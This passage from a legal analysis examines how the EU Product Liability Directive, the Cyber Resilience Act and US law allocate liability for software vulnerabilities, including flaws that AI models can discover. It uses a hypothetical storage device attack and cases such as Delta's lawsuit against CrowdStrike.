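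In the conclusions that legalguide.ie reprints, Burton held that the defence protects producers against unknown risks. Once accessible information reveals a risk, a producer that keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous. Germany's highest civil court had decided similarly in 1995, after a mineral water bottle exploded because of a hairline crack. Seven inspections had missed the crack, but people had long known that such bottles could explode.

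An Amsterdam court reached the opposite result in 1999. A patient had caught HIV from a donor whose infection was too recent for the standard test to detect. A newer test existed, but the court accepted that blood banks could not yet use it in practice for screening, and the defence succeeded. Burton doubted that the lawyers there had argued the point he had to decide. An Australian court also excused a seller of oysters that carried hepatitis A, though under a statute with slightly different wording.

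These cases raise the question of what "the defect" in the storage device is. If it is a memory error in code that reads picture files, programmers have known about such errors for decades. On Burton's reasoning, the vendor would have no defence, and AI would make no difference. Howells treats the millennium bug this way. He asks when the industry knew of the problem, not whether a company could have found each two-digit year in its code. The defence would then cover only new kinds of weakness, such as an attack on an encryption method that everyone had thought sound, and only until researchers published it.

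If the defect is the particular mistake in the preview code, nobody knew about it in February 2027, and the vendor can argue that nobody could have. There are good reasons to prefer this description. Most of the bags Burton was dealing with were clean and a few were infected, whereas every copy of the device's software contains the same mistake. Also, every vendor knows that its code probably contains errors of familiar kinds. If that general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, almost no software would be covered, even though legislators kept the defence in a law that expressly includes software and adjusted its timing to products that vendors can update.

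Neither argument is conclusive. The three cases below assume that courts adopt the narrower description, because what an AI model could have found matters only if they do.

### A model on general sale

If anyone with a credit card could use a model capable of finding the memory error in 2027, the defence would almost certainly fail. It would not matter that the vendor had never tried the model, or that no other maker of storage devices used AI, because the European Court of Justice excluded industry practice from the test. The test also ignores the price of the search. A block on searching compiled programs, like the one in Claude Opus 5, would not help the vendor's defence, because the vendor could search its source code instead. A vendor that bought the preview code from a supplier in compiled form would have a slightly better excuse, but the supplier could have searched the source code.

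The parties would argue mostly about whether the model could have found the error. The owner's expert can run the model on the 2027 code, but already knows roughly where the error is, and even a small hint can make a hard search easy. A fair test would give the model the whole program and no clues. The AI company may also have withdrawn the 2027 version of its model by trial. An open-weight model is better evidence, because anyone who kept a copy can run the same version years later.

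Models also give different results from one run to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a model finds the memory error in 5% of runs and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* runs finds it is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 95% for sixty runs. At $50 a run, sixty runs would cost $3,000. The vendor may have searched once, found nothing and honestly concluded that the code was clean, even though anyone who kept searching could have found the defect.

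It is difficult for a vendor to prove that no accessible model could have found the error. Its best evidence would be dated records showing that repeated searches with the strongest models it could get did not find the error. The vendor could also argue that an error is not discoverable in practice if a model reports it among hundreds of false ones. The Amsterdam judgment gives this argument some support, because the court asked whether blood banks could use the new test in practice. The argument will weaken as models produce fewer false reports.

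### A model open only to selected partners

Now suppose that in 2027 only one model could find the error, and the vendor had no access to it because its developer supplied it only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

On a strict reading, the model counts as accessible. Companies outside the developer were using it to find flaws, so the most advanced knowledge included the means of finding this one. On this reading, the vendor's exclusion is irrelevant, even if it applied to the access programme and was rejected, because the test is objective. The 1997 judgment explicitly sets aside both what the producer in question knew and what that producer "could have been apprised" of.

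The lenient reading starts from Tesauro's concern with how information actually circulates. A restricted AI model is harder to access than a journal that circulates only in Manchuria, because anyone who reads Chinese could travel there and read the journal, but nobody can use the model without its developer's approval. If it was unreasonable to expect a manufacturer to know of the Manchurian research, it seems more unreasonable to expect one to use a model that the developer refused to sell to it.

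Under the strict reading, a vendor is liable for failing to do something it had no means of doing, though strict liability often has that effect. The lenient reading may treat the same flaw differently in different companies. If two vendors use the same image library in their devices and only one has access to the model, a court that considers each vendor's own access would allow a defence only to the vendor without it. This is the kind of subjective test the Court ruled out. A court could avoid it by asking whether vendors in general could obtain the model.

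If the defence depends on whether knowledge was accessible, an AI provider's choice of customers affects the liability of companies it has never dealt with. A court may well find a model inaccessible if the provider admits only thirty large firms. If the provider instead admits every vendor that can verify its identity, the model becomes part of accessible knowledge, and even vendors that never applied lose the defence for flaws it could have found.

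For any one model, the readings may lead to different outcomes for only a short time. If open-weight models in 2027 still trail closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI estimated in 2026, anyone could download a model as capable as the restricted one by about September. The attack on the storage device comes nine months after that. If the vendor must answer for the whole period in which it controls the product, the lenient reading would not protect the vendor here. That reading would help mainly with attacks in the first months after a new model appears.

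Publication can end the defence sooner. If a partner used the restricted model to find the error in a shared image library, and the library's maintainers released a fix with a public notice, anyone could read about the flaw from that day. The vendor could no longer rely on its lack of access to the model.

### A model that nobody outside its developer can use

The vendor's position is strongest if the only model capable of finding the error never left the company that built the model. This is close to Burton's example of unpublished research inside a laboratory. Howells would probably agree, since he doubts that even telling colleagues about a discovery makes it accessible. The owner might reply that the model's developer had publicly announced what it could do. But the maker of a storage device would learn very little about its preview code from an announcement that a model has found flaws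 in a browser. The announcement would matter only if a court took the broader view of the defect, and under that view the vendor would lose even without it.

The defence becomes much weaker if the developer runs the model on the vendor's software and privately reports the flaw to the vendor. The knowledge is still inaccessible in the sense that the public does not have it, but courts are unlikely to let a vendor that knew about a flaw rely on everyone else's ignorance. They made the test objective to stop producers from pleading ignorance.

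The question is harder when a company both develops AI models and sells phones. Its unreleased model could find a flaw in its own phone, but nobody has run the model on the phone's software. If the company's private research counts as inaccessible, the company can use the defence even though it had the means to discover the flaw. A court might instead hold that knowledge is accessible to a company that owns it. That would be fairer to the phone's owner, but it would again make the result depend on who the vendor is.

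No court has ruled on any of these cases, and a dispute over a device sold in 2027 could take years to reach the Court of Justice.

### Whether vendors can still plead ignorance

Hans de Vries, chief cybersecurity and operational officer at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told the ESET World conference in Berlin on 19 May 2026 that companies no longer have any reason to say they did not know about a vulnerability in their software, because they can now see it and fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software* (2026) also quotes his warning that a company with vulnerable software will "probably be litigated because you should have seen the problem".

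His conclusion describes the Directive correctly, but AI is not the reason. Producers have been unable to rely on their own ignorance since at least 1997, when the European Court of Justice held that they are presumed to have the most advanced accessible knowledge. "Should have seen" is also the language of negligence, whereas this defence requires the vendor to show that nobody could have seen the problem.

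His factual claim is too broad. Models miss flaws, and when he spoke, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Paul Chichester, director of operations at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was more cautious at the same conference, predicting that vendors would one day be keen to use AI to remove vulnerabilities from their products, whereas de Vries said they could do it "right now".

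De Vries's remarks do not bind any court, and ENISA has no power to decide what the Directive means, but a claimant could still use the remarks as evidence. If a vendor sells a device in 2027 and later argues that its industry did not know what AI could find, it will have to explain how that could be true when the EU's cybersecurity agency had publicly described it the year before. The remarks would help much less in proving that a particular model available to that vendor could have found the error in the preview code.

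## What the Cyber Resilience Act makes vendors look for, fix and report

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires vendors to test their products and fix flaws, even if the flaws harm no one. Under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a vendor that never tests its software pays nothing unless a flaw harms someone. The Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without national laws to implement it. It covers hardware and software that companies supply in the EU if it can connect to another device or a network.

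The Act protects businesses as well as families, so it covers the office software and factory equipment whose failures the Directive mostly leaves uncompensated. It excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own rules. Software that runs only on the vendor's servers is usually excluded too, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance published on 27 July 2026. But a remote service that a product needs, such as the one that lets the family reach its photographs from a phone, counts as part of the product, as it does under the Directive. The guidance is not binding, though national authorities will probably follow it.

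The family's storage device reached the market in February 2027, ten months before the Act's main duties begin on 11 December 2027. If the vendor launches a successor in February 2028, the new model will have to meet all of those duties.

### What the vendor must do before and after release

Article 13 sets out the vendor's duties and refers to Annex I for the details. Part I of the annex lists security properties the product must have, and Part II lists what the vendor must do about vulnerabilities.

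| Duty | Where | What the storage vendor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | Article 13(2) to (4) | Write down how someone might attack the device and what harm would follow, and keep the document up to date |
| Ship without known exploitable vulnerabilities | Annex I, Part I, point 2(a) | Deal with such flaws before release |
| Keep records | Article 13(7); Annex I, Part II, point 1 | List the device's vulnerabilities and its software components |
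| Repair | Annex I, Part II, point 2 | Fix vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risk they pose |
| Test | Annex I, Part II, point 3 | Test the device's security effectively and regularly |
| Disclose | Annex I, Part II, points 4 and 5 | Publish details of fixed flaws, and have a policy for receiving reports from outsiders |
| Warn suppliers | Article 13(6) | Tell the maintainers of a component about a flaw in it |
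| Support the product | Article 13(8) | Handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people will use the device for less time |

The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities covers only those that an attacker could use "under practical operational conditions" (Article 3(41)), so an error in code that the device never runs would not count. The Act does not define "known", but the word must include flaws that the vendor has confirmed itself. According to Recital 66, the EU's public vulnerability database will help vendors detect known exploitable vulnerabilities in their products, which suggests that a published flaw counts as known even if the vendor never looked it up.

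A flaw that nobody has found is not known, even if an AI model could find it, so the vendor can lawfully ship a device that contains it. Under the Directive, the same flaw may be discoverable, and then the vendor loses the development risk defence. A vendor can therefore comply with this part of the Act and still owe compensation.

The testing duty limits a vendor's ability to defend itself by saying it did not look for vulnerabilities. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance, a vendor may not simply repeat the same tests at intervals. It has to review whether new threats or vulnerabilities call for different tests, and to test riskier products more often. The Act is meant to be technology-neutral and does not tell anyone to use AI. Mayoral-Vilches notes that it mentions AI only when referring to the EU's separate AI Act. The Act comes closest to requiring AI vulnerability discovery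 by requiring that tests be effective. A vendor that in 2028 still relies on a scanner it bought in 2024, while attackers use AI models, will find it hard to argue that its tests meet that requirement.

ENISA warns that the cost of new AI models could keep small European manufacturers from using them to test their products. The Act offers them limited relief, because the guidance on the Act measures a product's remaining risk against a legal threshold, not what the vendor can afford.

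Vendors must support most products for at least five years. Under recital 60, they should support routers and operating systems for longer because people keep them longer. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. A vendor that releases successive versions of its software may be allowed to fix only the latest one, if customers can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their equipment. Under the European Commission's guidance, a minor update does not automatically start a new five-year period, according to a commentary by an industry group, the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026). A vendor's liability under the Directive can last five years longer than the minimum support period.

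For most products, the vendor checks its own compliance and then applies the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules. Products such as smart door locks and baby monitors face stricter checks. Vendors can show compliance more easily by following an official European standard, because a product that meets one is presumed to comply. No such standard was available for any product when the Commission published its guidance in July 2026, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial site about the Act.

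Under Article 64, authorities can fine a vendor up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Annex I or the duties in Articles 13 and 14. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €50 million. Breaching most other duties carries a fine of up to €10 million or 2%, and giving authorities false or misleading information carries one of up to €5 million or 1%. Authorities can also order a product withdrawn from the market, which could hurt a small vendor more than a fine.

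### Flaws in other people's code

Suppose the vendor runs an AI model on the new device's software before release and finds a memory error in the open-source library that makes preview images. Article 13(6) requires the vendor to repair the error in its own device, report it to the library's maintainers, and share any fix it has written with them. The final guidance lets vendors use existing disclosure channels for this, although the Cybersecurity Coalition had feared that the Commission would prescribe a format.

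One vendor's search can therefore protect every product that uses the library. But many vendors may run similar models on the same code and report the same error, which can overload the maintainers. ENISA says a bug bounty platform (a service that pays people for reporting flaws) stopped taking new submissions to its open-source programme after a surge of AI-assisted reports of mixed quality. Companies that ENISA spoke to say the quality has since improved, but people still have to check each report. A report that includes a working fix saves the maintainers some of the effort.

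The maintainers of an open-source library may have no duty to act on a vulnerability report. The Act does not cover volunteers who give a library away or people who contribute code to a project that others control. A foundation or company that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use is an "open-source software steward" and has a few duties under Article 24. It must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with authorities that want to reduce a risk. It must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that it takes part in developing the software.

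A steward does not have to meet the vendor's repair and support duties, and Article 64 exempts it from fines. The Coalition complains that the guidance still leaves unclear whether an organisation that gives only incidental support becomes a steward. Either way, the vendor that sells the device remains responsible for fixing the error in it.

### Reporting an attack

Unlike the Act's main duties, the reporting duty in Article 14 already applies, and it covers the 2027 storage device. The vendor must report once it becomes aware of an actively exploited vulnerability.

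Suppose owners start complaining about wiped disks on Monday 5 June 2028. At 10:00 on Wednesday, the vendor's engineers establish from a customer's logs that someone broke in through the login flaw. The vendor then has three deadlines:

- **24 hours:** By 10:00 on Thursday, it must send an early warning that names the EU countries where it knows the device is on sale.
- **72 hours:** By 10:00 on Saturday, it must describe the product, the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the vendor and its customers can do about them.
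- **14 days after a fix or workaround:** If the first remedy is a patch on 20 June, a final report is due by 4 July. It must cover the flaw's severity and impact, the patch, and anything the vendor knows about the attacker.

The vendor files these reports once, through a platform that ENISA runs, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. They go to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). For a vendor based outside the EU with no representative there, this is normally the CSIRT in the importer's country. The CSIRT that receives the report passes it to its counterparts wherever the device is on sale, but can delay this if spreading the details would be dangerous, for example because a patch is about to come out. The vendor must also warn affected customers. If it is slow to do so, the CSIRTs can.

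Vendors also have to report severe security incidents, such as an attacker planting malicious code in the channel that delivers updates. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the second one.

Nobody would have had to report the login flaw if a researcher or an AI model had found it in May and no attacker had used it. Under Recital 68, mandatory notification should not apply to vulnerabilities that people discover without malicious intent, through good-faith testing or investigation. A vendor whose AI tools find 500 flaws in a day must therefore record and deal with them all, but does not have to report them to the authorities. If a vendor learns of a flaw from a researcher and then finds evidence that criminals are using it too, Article 14 applies from that moment, because a recital cannot override an article.

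Because only the reporting duty applies to older products, the vendor must tell the authorities about the attacks on its 2027 device, but the Act does not require it to produce a patch. The vendor's main reason to produce one is its liability under the Directive.

The reporting clock starts when a vendor "becomes aware", which the Commission interprets as the point when an initial assessment gives the vendor a reasonable degree of certainty. In the example, the clock therefore starts on Wednesday, not with Monday's complaints. The reporting platform opened on schedule on 11 September 2026 but, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, does not yet record when the vendor became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Vendors therefore have to prove the time from their own records, and an authority that suspects a late report will have to ask for those records.

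The reporting duty also began before the Act's fines applied. Under Article 71, as adopted in 2024, the duty in Article 14 applies from September 2026, but the fines in Article 64 apply only from December 2027. Even then, Article 64 exempts micro and small enterprises from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is not due until September 2028, so anyone outside the authorities may have to wait some time to judge how well vendors are complying.

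Under Article 17(4), the "mere act of notification" does not increase the vendor's liability, but the article does not bar a claimant from using the facts in the report.

### When a vendor may wait to fix a flaw

Vendors must fix flaws "without delay", but the phrase has to allow them some time, since a rushed patch can break the device and no company can repair hundreds of flaws on the same day. *Product Risks Today* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reports the Commission's position that a vendor must weigh the danger of the flaw (its severity, how easily an attacker could use it and the harm that could follow) against any genuine reason for a short delay. For example, a slightly later release might fix several other flaws too, or an immediate patch might take a critical system offline. Cost, commercial strategy and the vendor's willingness to take risks do not justify leaving a known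 flaw in place.

The same reasoning applies to a flaw found just before a product launch. The vendor may weigh a short delay against releasing on schedule, as long as it bases the decision on risk. The Commission's reading is more lenient than the Annex I requirement read on its own, which is that products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Commission can defend this reading because the annex ties the requirement to the vendor's risk assessment. But only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so a vendor that ships with a known flaw risks a court reading the annex more strictly.

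ENISA's *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026) turns this into a routine that a small company can follow. For each vulnerability, the vendor decides whether to fix it, reduce the risk in some other way, or accept it until a set date. The vendor records the decision, the dates and the person responsible, for which a spreadsheet is enough. The playbook gives 48 hours as an example target for assessing critical flaws, but lets the vendor choose how many days to allow for releasing a fix.

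For the new storage device, a flaw that lets strangers log in from the internet would have to be fixed before launch. If a flaw affects a file-sharing feature that few customers use, the vendor might switch the feature off until a patch is ready. If a flaw lets someone who already has the administrator's password crash the device, the vendor might accept it for three months. The time limit matters because an attacker may later combine a minor flaw with others, and ENISA warns that AI models are good at finding such combinations. On AI, ENISA advises putting less effort into finding vulnerabilities and more into deciding which to deal with first.

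To help with that choice, ENISA recommends the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw, and the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, a format for stating whether a flaw in a component affects a particular product. Public scores exist only for published flaws, so a vendor cannot use them to rank undisclosed flaws found by its own AI search.

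Freshfields advises vendors to document their reasons so they can defend their decisions later. The same records would show a claimant which flaws the vendor knew about and when it decided to wait.

### How a breach of the Act helps someone who sues

The Cyber Resilience Act sets many of the mandatory safety requirements covered by Article 10(2)(b) of the Product Liability Directive. If a product breaches one of them, a court presumes that it is defective.

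Suppose the vendor's engineers confirm the login flaw in the new device in January 2028, and the vendor ships the device without fixing it in February because a delay would be expensive. An attacker then erases a customer's files. The customer obtains the vendor's records through the court and shows that the device reached the market with a known exploitable vulnerability. Annex I also requires products to protect stored data from unauthorised changes, so the customer can easily connect its requirements to the erased files. The court presumes that the device was defective unless the vendor proves it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The customer must still show that the attacker used this flaw.

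The presumption is less certain when the vendor breaks a rule about its own procedures. Article 10(2)(b) covers requirements that the product fails to meet, and Article 6 of the Act separates products, which must comply with Part I of Annex I, from the vendor's processes, which must comply with Part II. A vendor that sends its early warning two days late, or publishes no contact address for researchers, breaks the Act without necessarily making the device less safe. Failure to repair a flaw after release is harder to classify. The vendor could argue that this too is a matter of procedure, but the customer may not need the presumption, because the Directive already covers defects caused by missing security updates.

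The presumption also does not help claimants recover losses that the Directive does not cover, such as a company's lost production, even if the vendor clearly breached the Act.

The Act's main duties can support the presumption only for products that have to meet them, generally those placed on the market from 11 December 2027. The family with the 2027 device cannot rely on those duties, even though the attack came in June 2028. It would need another mandatory rule. If the device has Wi-Fi, that could be the security requirements that have applied to internet-connected radio equipment since August 2025. If the vendor substantially modifies an older product after December 2027, only the modified part has to comply with the Act, according to the Coalition's account of the guidance.

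The date applies differently to devices and downloadable software. Each storage device is placed on the market separately, so one that first reaches the market in January 2028 must comply even if it was designed in 2025. Orrick notes that the Commission treats a software version as placed on the market only once, when the vendor first supplies it. An app released in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the main duties even when someone downloads it in 2029, unless the vendor has substantially modified it.

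### Whether AI agents defeat the Act

Mayoral-Vilches argued in July 2026 that the Act will certify products "against a world that has already left the building". The paper contends that the process the Act requires makes products secure only if four assumptions hold:

- Finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill.
- A vendor can know a product's exploitable vulnerabilities on the day it ships.
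- Exploitation is rare and distinct enough to notice.
- Vendors can repair flaws before attackers use them.

According to the paper, the Act can still work if the first assumption fails. If AI agents find more flaws than a vendor can fix, the vendor can concentrate on the most dangerous ones and document its choices. The paper predicted that official guidance would move towards judging vendors on how well they prioritise, and the documents the Commission and ENISA published the same month largely do this.

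The paper argues that losing the other three breaks the Act. A device can pass its assessment in February and become easy to attack in March, without anyone changing it, because a new AI agent can find a flaw that nobody knew about. The vendor has to repeat the formal assessment only after a "substantial modification" of the product, and an improvement in attackers' abilities doesn't count as one. Constant automated attacks would also make "actively exploited" useless as a trigger for reports, and repairs would come too late. In the paper's data, the share of exploited flaws that attackers could use on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% in 2018 to 54% in 2025.

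Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a company that sells AI security agents. The paper proposes using such agents to test and defend products continuously as a remedy, and tests this approach with the company's own product on two robots. An attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives against an undefended humanoid robot and 14% against a defended one. For a robotic lawn mower, the figures were 75% and 8%. These results support using AI to defend devices, but they are not evidence that the Act prevents vendors from doing so or makes it pointless.

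The Act does take some account of attackers' growing abilities, because the vendor's duties continue after the one-time formal assessment. Article 3(37) defines risk partly by the likelihood of an incident, which rises when attacks become cheaper, and Article 13(3) requires the vendor to update its risk assessment during the support period. Under the July guidance, the vendor must also revise its tests as new threats appear. If it has reason to believe that the device no longer meets the requirements, Article 13(21) requires it to correct the problem immediately, or to withdraw or recall the device. A vendor could meet these duties with the continuous AI testing that Mayoral-Vilches recommends, without any amendment to the Act.

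The argument about reporting does not distinguish attempted attacks from successful ones. Criminals may probe every storage device on the internet, but the vendor has nothing to report until there is reliable evidence that a criminal has exploited a vulnerability. The paper's other concern, that AI-driven attacks may leave fainter traces, is harder to answer. The vendor usually cannot monitor devices in its customers' homes, and it has no duty to report an attack it never learns about.

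As for repair, the paper's figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which it puts at under 1% of all published vulnerabilities, and leave out those that vendors fixed before anyone attacked. The paper acknowledges this limit, and also that most of the fall in attack times came before capable AI agents existed. Automatic updates, which the Act requires for many consumer products, will get patches installed sooner. They will help less in factories, where an automatic update could interrupt production and the Act does not require one.

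The paper also criticizes the tools for deciding what to fix first. Among 1,632 exploited vulnerabilities in the EU's database, those with the highest exploit prediction scores were attacked later than the others. But the scores are meant to separate the flaws attackers will use from the far larger number they will not, and a sample of only exploited flaws cannot test whether they do.

The criticism of the CE mark is more persuasive. A customer who buys the storage device in 2029 will see the same mark whether the vendor searches the software every night with the latest AI model or has barely looked at it since launch. Unlike the customer, an authority can find out which is true by demanding the vendor's test records.

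## Vendor liability in the United States: current law and proposals

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's Product Liability Directive or Cyber Resilience Act. Someone who loses files or money because of insecure software usually has to sue under state law, either for breach of contract or in tort, which covers negligence and defective products. If the family with the wiped storage device lived in an American city and a data recovery firm charged them $900, they would usually have to bring one of these claims to recover the money.

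### Why customers rarely recover their losses

The family probably accepted a licence when it set up the device. Vendors routinely use licences to exclude implied warranties and tort liability, or to cap what they will pay (Musser, 2025, *Software Torts and Software Contracts*). US courts routinely enforce these terms, even in standard forms the customer could not negotiate, whereas the EU's Directive makes them void against an injured person. A vendor that promised in writing that its software was secure could still be liable for breaking that promise, but very few vendors make one.

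If the licence did not end the case, the economic loss rule probably would. Under this rule, someone who carelessly causes a purely financial loss, without injuring anyone or damaging property, generally owes no compensation in tort. Courts say the rule prevents one careless act from creating unlimited liability to strangers, and stops buyers from using tort law to get a remedy that their contract did not provide. Musser counts deleted data, exposed data and computer shutdowns as purely economic harm, so the rule covers most of the harm that faulty software causes, and the family would usually have to pay the $900 itself.

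States apply the economic loss rule differently. When customers sued the retailer Target over a data breach, a federal court in Minnesota examined the rule in eleven states and found that in six of them it did not automatically bar the claims. The rule does not cover physical injury. Courts have let cases proceed over a heart monitor that malfunctioned and burned a patient's heart, and over a truck that stalled in an intersection because of a computer chip in its fuel system.

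Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts disagree about whether software is one. According to the legal blog Drug & Device Law (2025), the majority rule is that electronic data is not a product. This matters less to a family with a claim over a storage device, which is a physical object, than to someone who lost files through an app.

The family would also have to prove that the flaw caused the loss, without the Directive's presumptions. In South Carolina, parents sued the maker of a baby monitor after their child died, claiming that a software error had silenced its alarm. In 2012 the state's supreme court accepted that such a claim could succeed, but the parents lost because their expert evidence on "complex issues of computer science" was inadequate. AI may make such evidence cheaper, but it can't help with the licence or the economic loss rule, which are questions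 of law that a judge can decide before anyone examines the code.

Installing fixes also costs customers money, even when nobody attacks them. In 2021, researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source library. One federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it, or about sixteen years of full-time work for one person. As Musser notes, this looks much like the cost of repairing a product, which customers generally bear unless their contract provides otherwise. AI is adding to the work. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

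### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court, putting its losses at more than $500 million. Delta's case was much easier than the family's in two respects. There was no attacker, so Delta did not have to show how a criminal got in, and it could afford good lawyers and experts.

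Delta's contract with CrowdStrike was still a serious obstacle. It excluded indirect and consequential losses, and CrowdStrike argues that it caps any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. That would be less than 2% of the losses Delta alleges.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe decided which of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike could go ahead. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* quotes the judge's view that Delta's arguments "would eviscerate" the economic loss rule, and that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid the rule. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that the same decision let Delta pursue much of its lawsuit. The headlines conflict because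 the judge narrowed the case but let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which is far more serious than ordinary carelessness. Courts are often unwilling to let a contract excuse gross negligence, so that claim could be worth much more than the others.

Delta may also pursue a computer trespass claim alleging that CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised backdoor, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike says Delta refused its help and had flawed systems that made the outage worse. The parties therefore disagree about how much of the loss the vendor caused, even though no hacker was involved.

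A court dismissed a lawsuit against CrowdStrike by airline passengers in June 2025, according to SecurityWeek. In January 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed another by shareholders, who said the company had hidden that its testing was inadequate. Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026) reports that the judge found the shareholders had not plausibly alleged false statements or an intent to defraud. Delta's case was still pending then, eighteen months after the outage.

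### Regulators and federal contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company regardless of licence terms or the economic loss rule. It enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 2015 case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court accepted that some forms of inadequate security can be unfair. Musser cites a review of 47 FTC cases that suggests the agency has insisted on a consistent set of minimum practices. But it acts sporadically, its authority over security remains in doubt, and the penalties do not compensate victims.

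The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, has a narrower power. In 2024, a federal court ruled that the agency could sue SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach its customers, over misleading statements about security. The court rejected the agency's claim that existing statutes also required the company to have particular security measures. A storage vendor that says little about security would be at less risk of such a case than one that boasts about it.

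Federal procurement rules once seemed likely to expose many more vendors to liability. In 2021 the Biden administration ordered security requirements for companies that sell software to the government, and agencies later had to collect signed attestations from vendors that they followed secure development practices. A vendor that signed falsely risked a claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. That law allows the government to recover three times its loss, and a whistleblower inside the company can start the case. The risk depended on a false statement, so a vendor that described its methods honestly but missed a flaw had not committed fraud.

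The Trump administration dismantled this system in stages. In June 2025 it revoked parts of a late Biden order that would have imposed stricter requirements on the government's software suppliers. It also withdrew a plan to write the attestation form into the general federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026, White House budget director Vought ended the requirement for agencies to collect the form, calling the old policy "unproven and burdensome" (*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, 2026).

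Agencies may still choose to use the form. They may also require vendors to supply a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. Each agency must still have its own policy for checking the software it buys. A vendor may now get strict questions from one agency and none from another. A vendor that lies on the form could still face a False Claims Act case.

### The 2023 strategy and the designs that followed

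Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts, to rethink the country's approach to cybersecurity. In March 2020 the commission proposed making companies that assemble finished products liable for attacks that exploit known flaws they had not patched. The government had not adopted this proposal by late 2024, although it had adopted about 80% of the commission's 82 recommendations, according to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*.

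The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 called for a broader law that would place responsibility on those best able to prevent harm, rather than on users or the open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* notes that the strategy paired liability with an "adaptable safe harbor framework", which would protect vendors that developed and maintained their software securely. The strategy was a policy statement and did not change the law. White House staff then consulted lawyers, developers and companies, and expected to finish by the end of March 2025, but the administration left office that January.

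Academics and policy researchers had meanwhile worked out several ways to write such a law, and Musser surveys them. None has been enacted.

Bryan Choi would apply negligence law and judge software developers as professionals, much as courts judge doctors accused of malpractice. Charlotte Tschider also focuses on what counts as reasonable security, and argues that vendors should be able to get certified in advance as qualifying for a safe harbor. Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky would treat software as a product and ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. They would also make liability waivers unenforceable and relax the economic loss rule.

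Jim Dempsey proposes three rules. A vendor would be automatically liable for harm resulting from its use of any practice on a list of the worst coding practices, and would have a safe harbor if it followed secure ones. Ordinary product liability rules would apply to the remaining cases. Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky propose an "inverse safe harbor", which would take protection away from vendors that make particularly bad mistakes. They would base it on the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw.

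Musser would limit who can sue by having developers owe a professional's duty of care only to customers with whom they have a contract or something close to one. But the duty would cover ordinary software errors as well as vulnerabilities.

| Design | What it would reward | Whether an AI scan would count |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for known, unpatched flaws (Solarium Commission) | Fast patching | No, because the vendor has no duty to look for unknown flaws |
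| Standard of care (Choi, Tschider) | Careful development and testing | Yes, as evidence of care, if the vendor acts on the results |
| Defective design (Sharma and Zipursky) | Safer code, however the vendor achieves it | Mainly through the flaws it helps to remove |
| Forbidden practices (Dempsey, Bambauer and Teplinsky) | Avoiding the mistakes on the list | It can find such mistakes, but is no defence if it misses one |
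| Safe harbor for secure development (2023 strategy, Dempsey) | Following the written standard | Only if the standard includes it |
| Malpractice with limited claimants (Musser) | Professional care towards customers | Yes, as under a standard of care, but only customers could rely on it |

The storage device's missing login check is the sort of basic mistake that a list of forbidden practices would probably include, so the vendor would be liable for it whether or not it had used AI. Liability for the memory error in the preview code would depend on the design of the law. Under the Solarium Commission's rule, the vendor would not be liable because nobody knew about the error. Under a standard of care, the family could argue that a reasonable vendor would have checked the code with an AI model.

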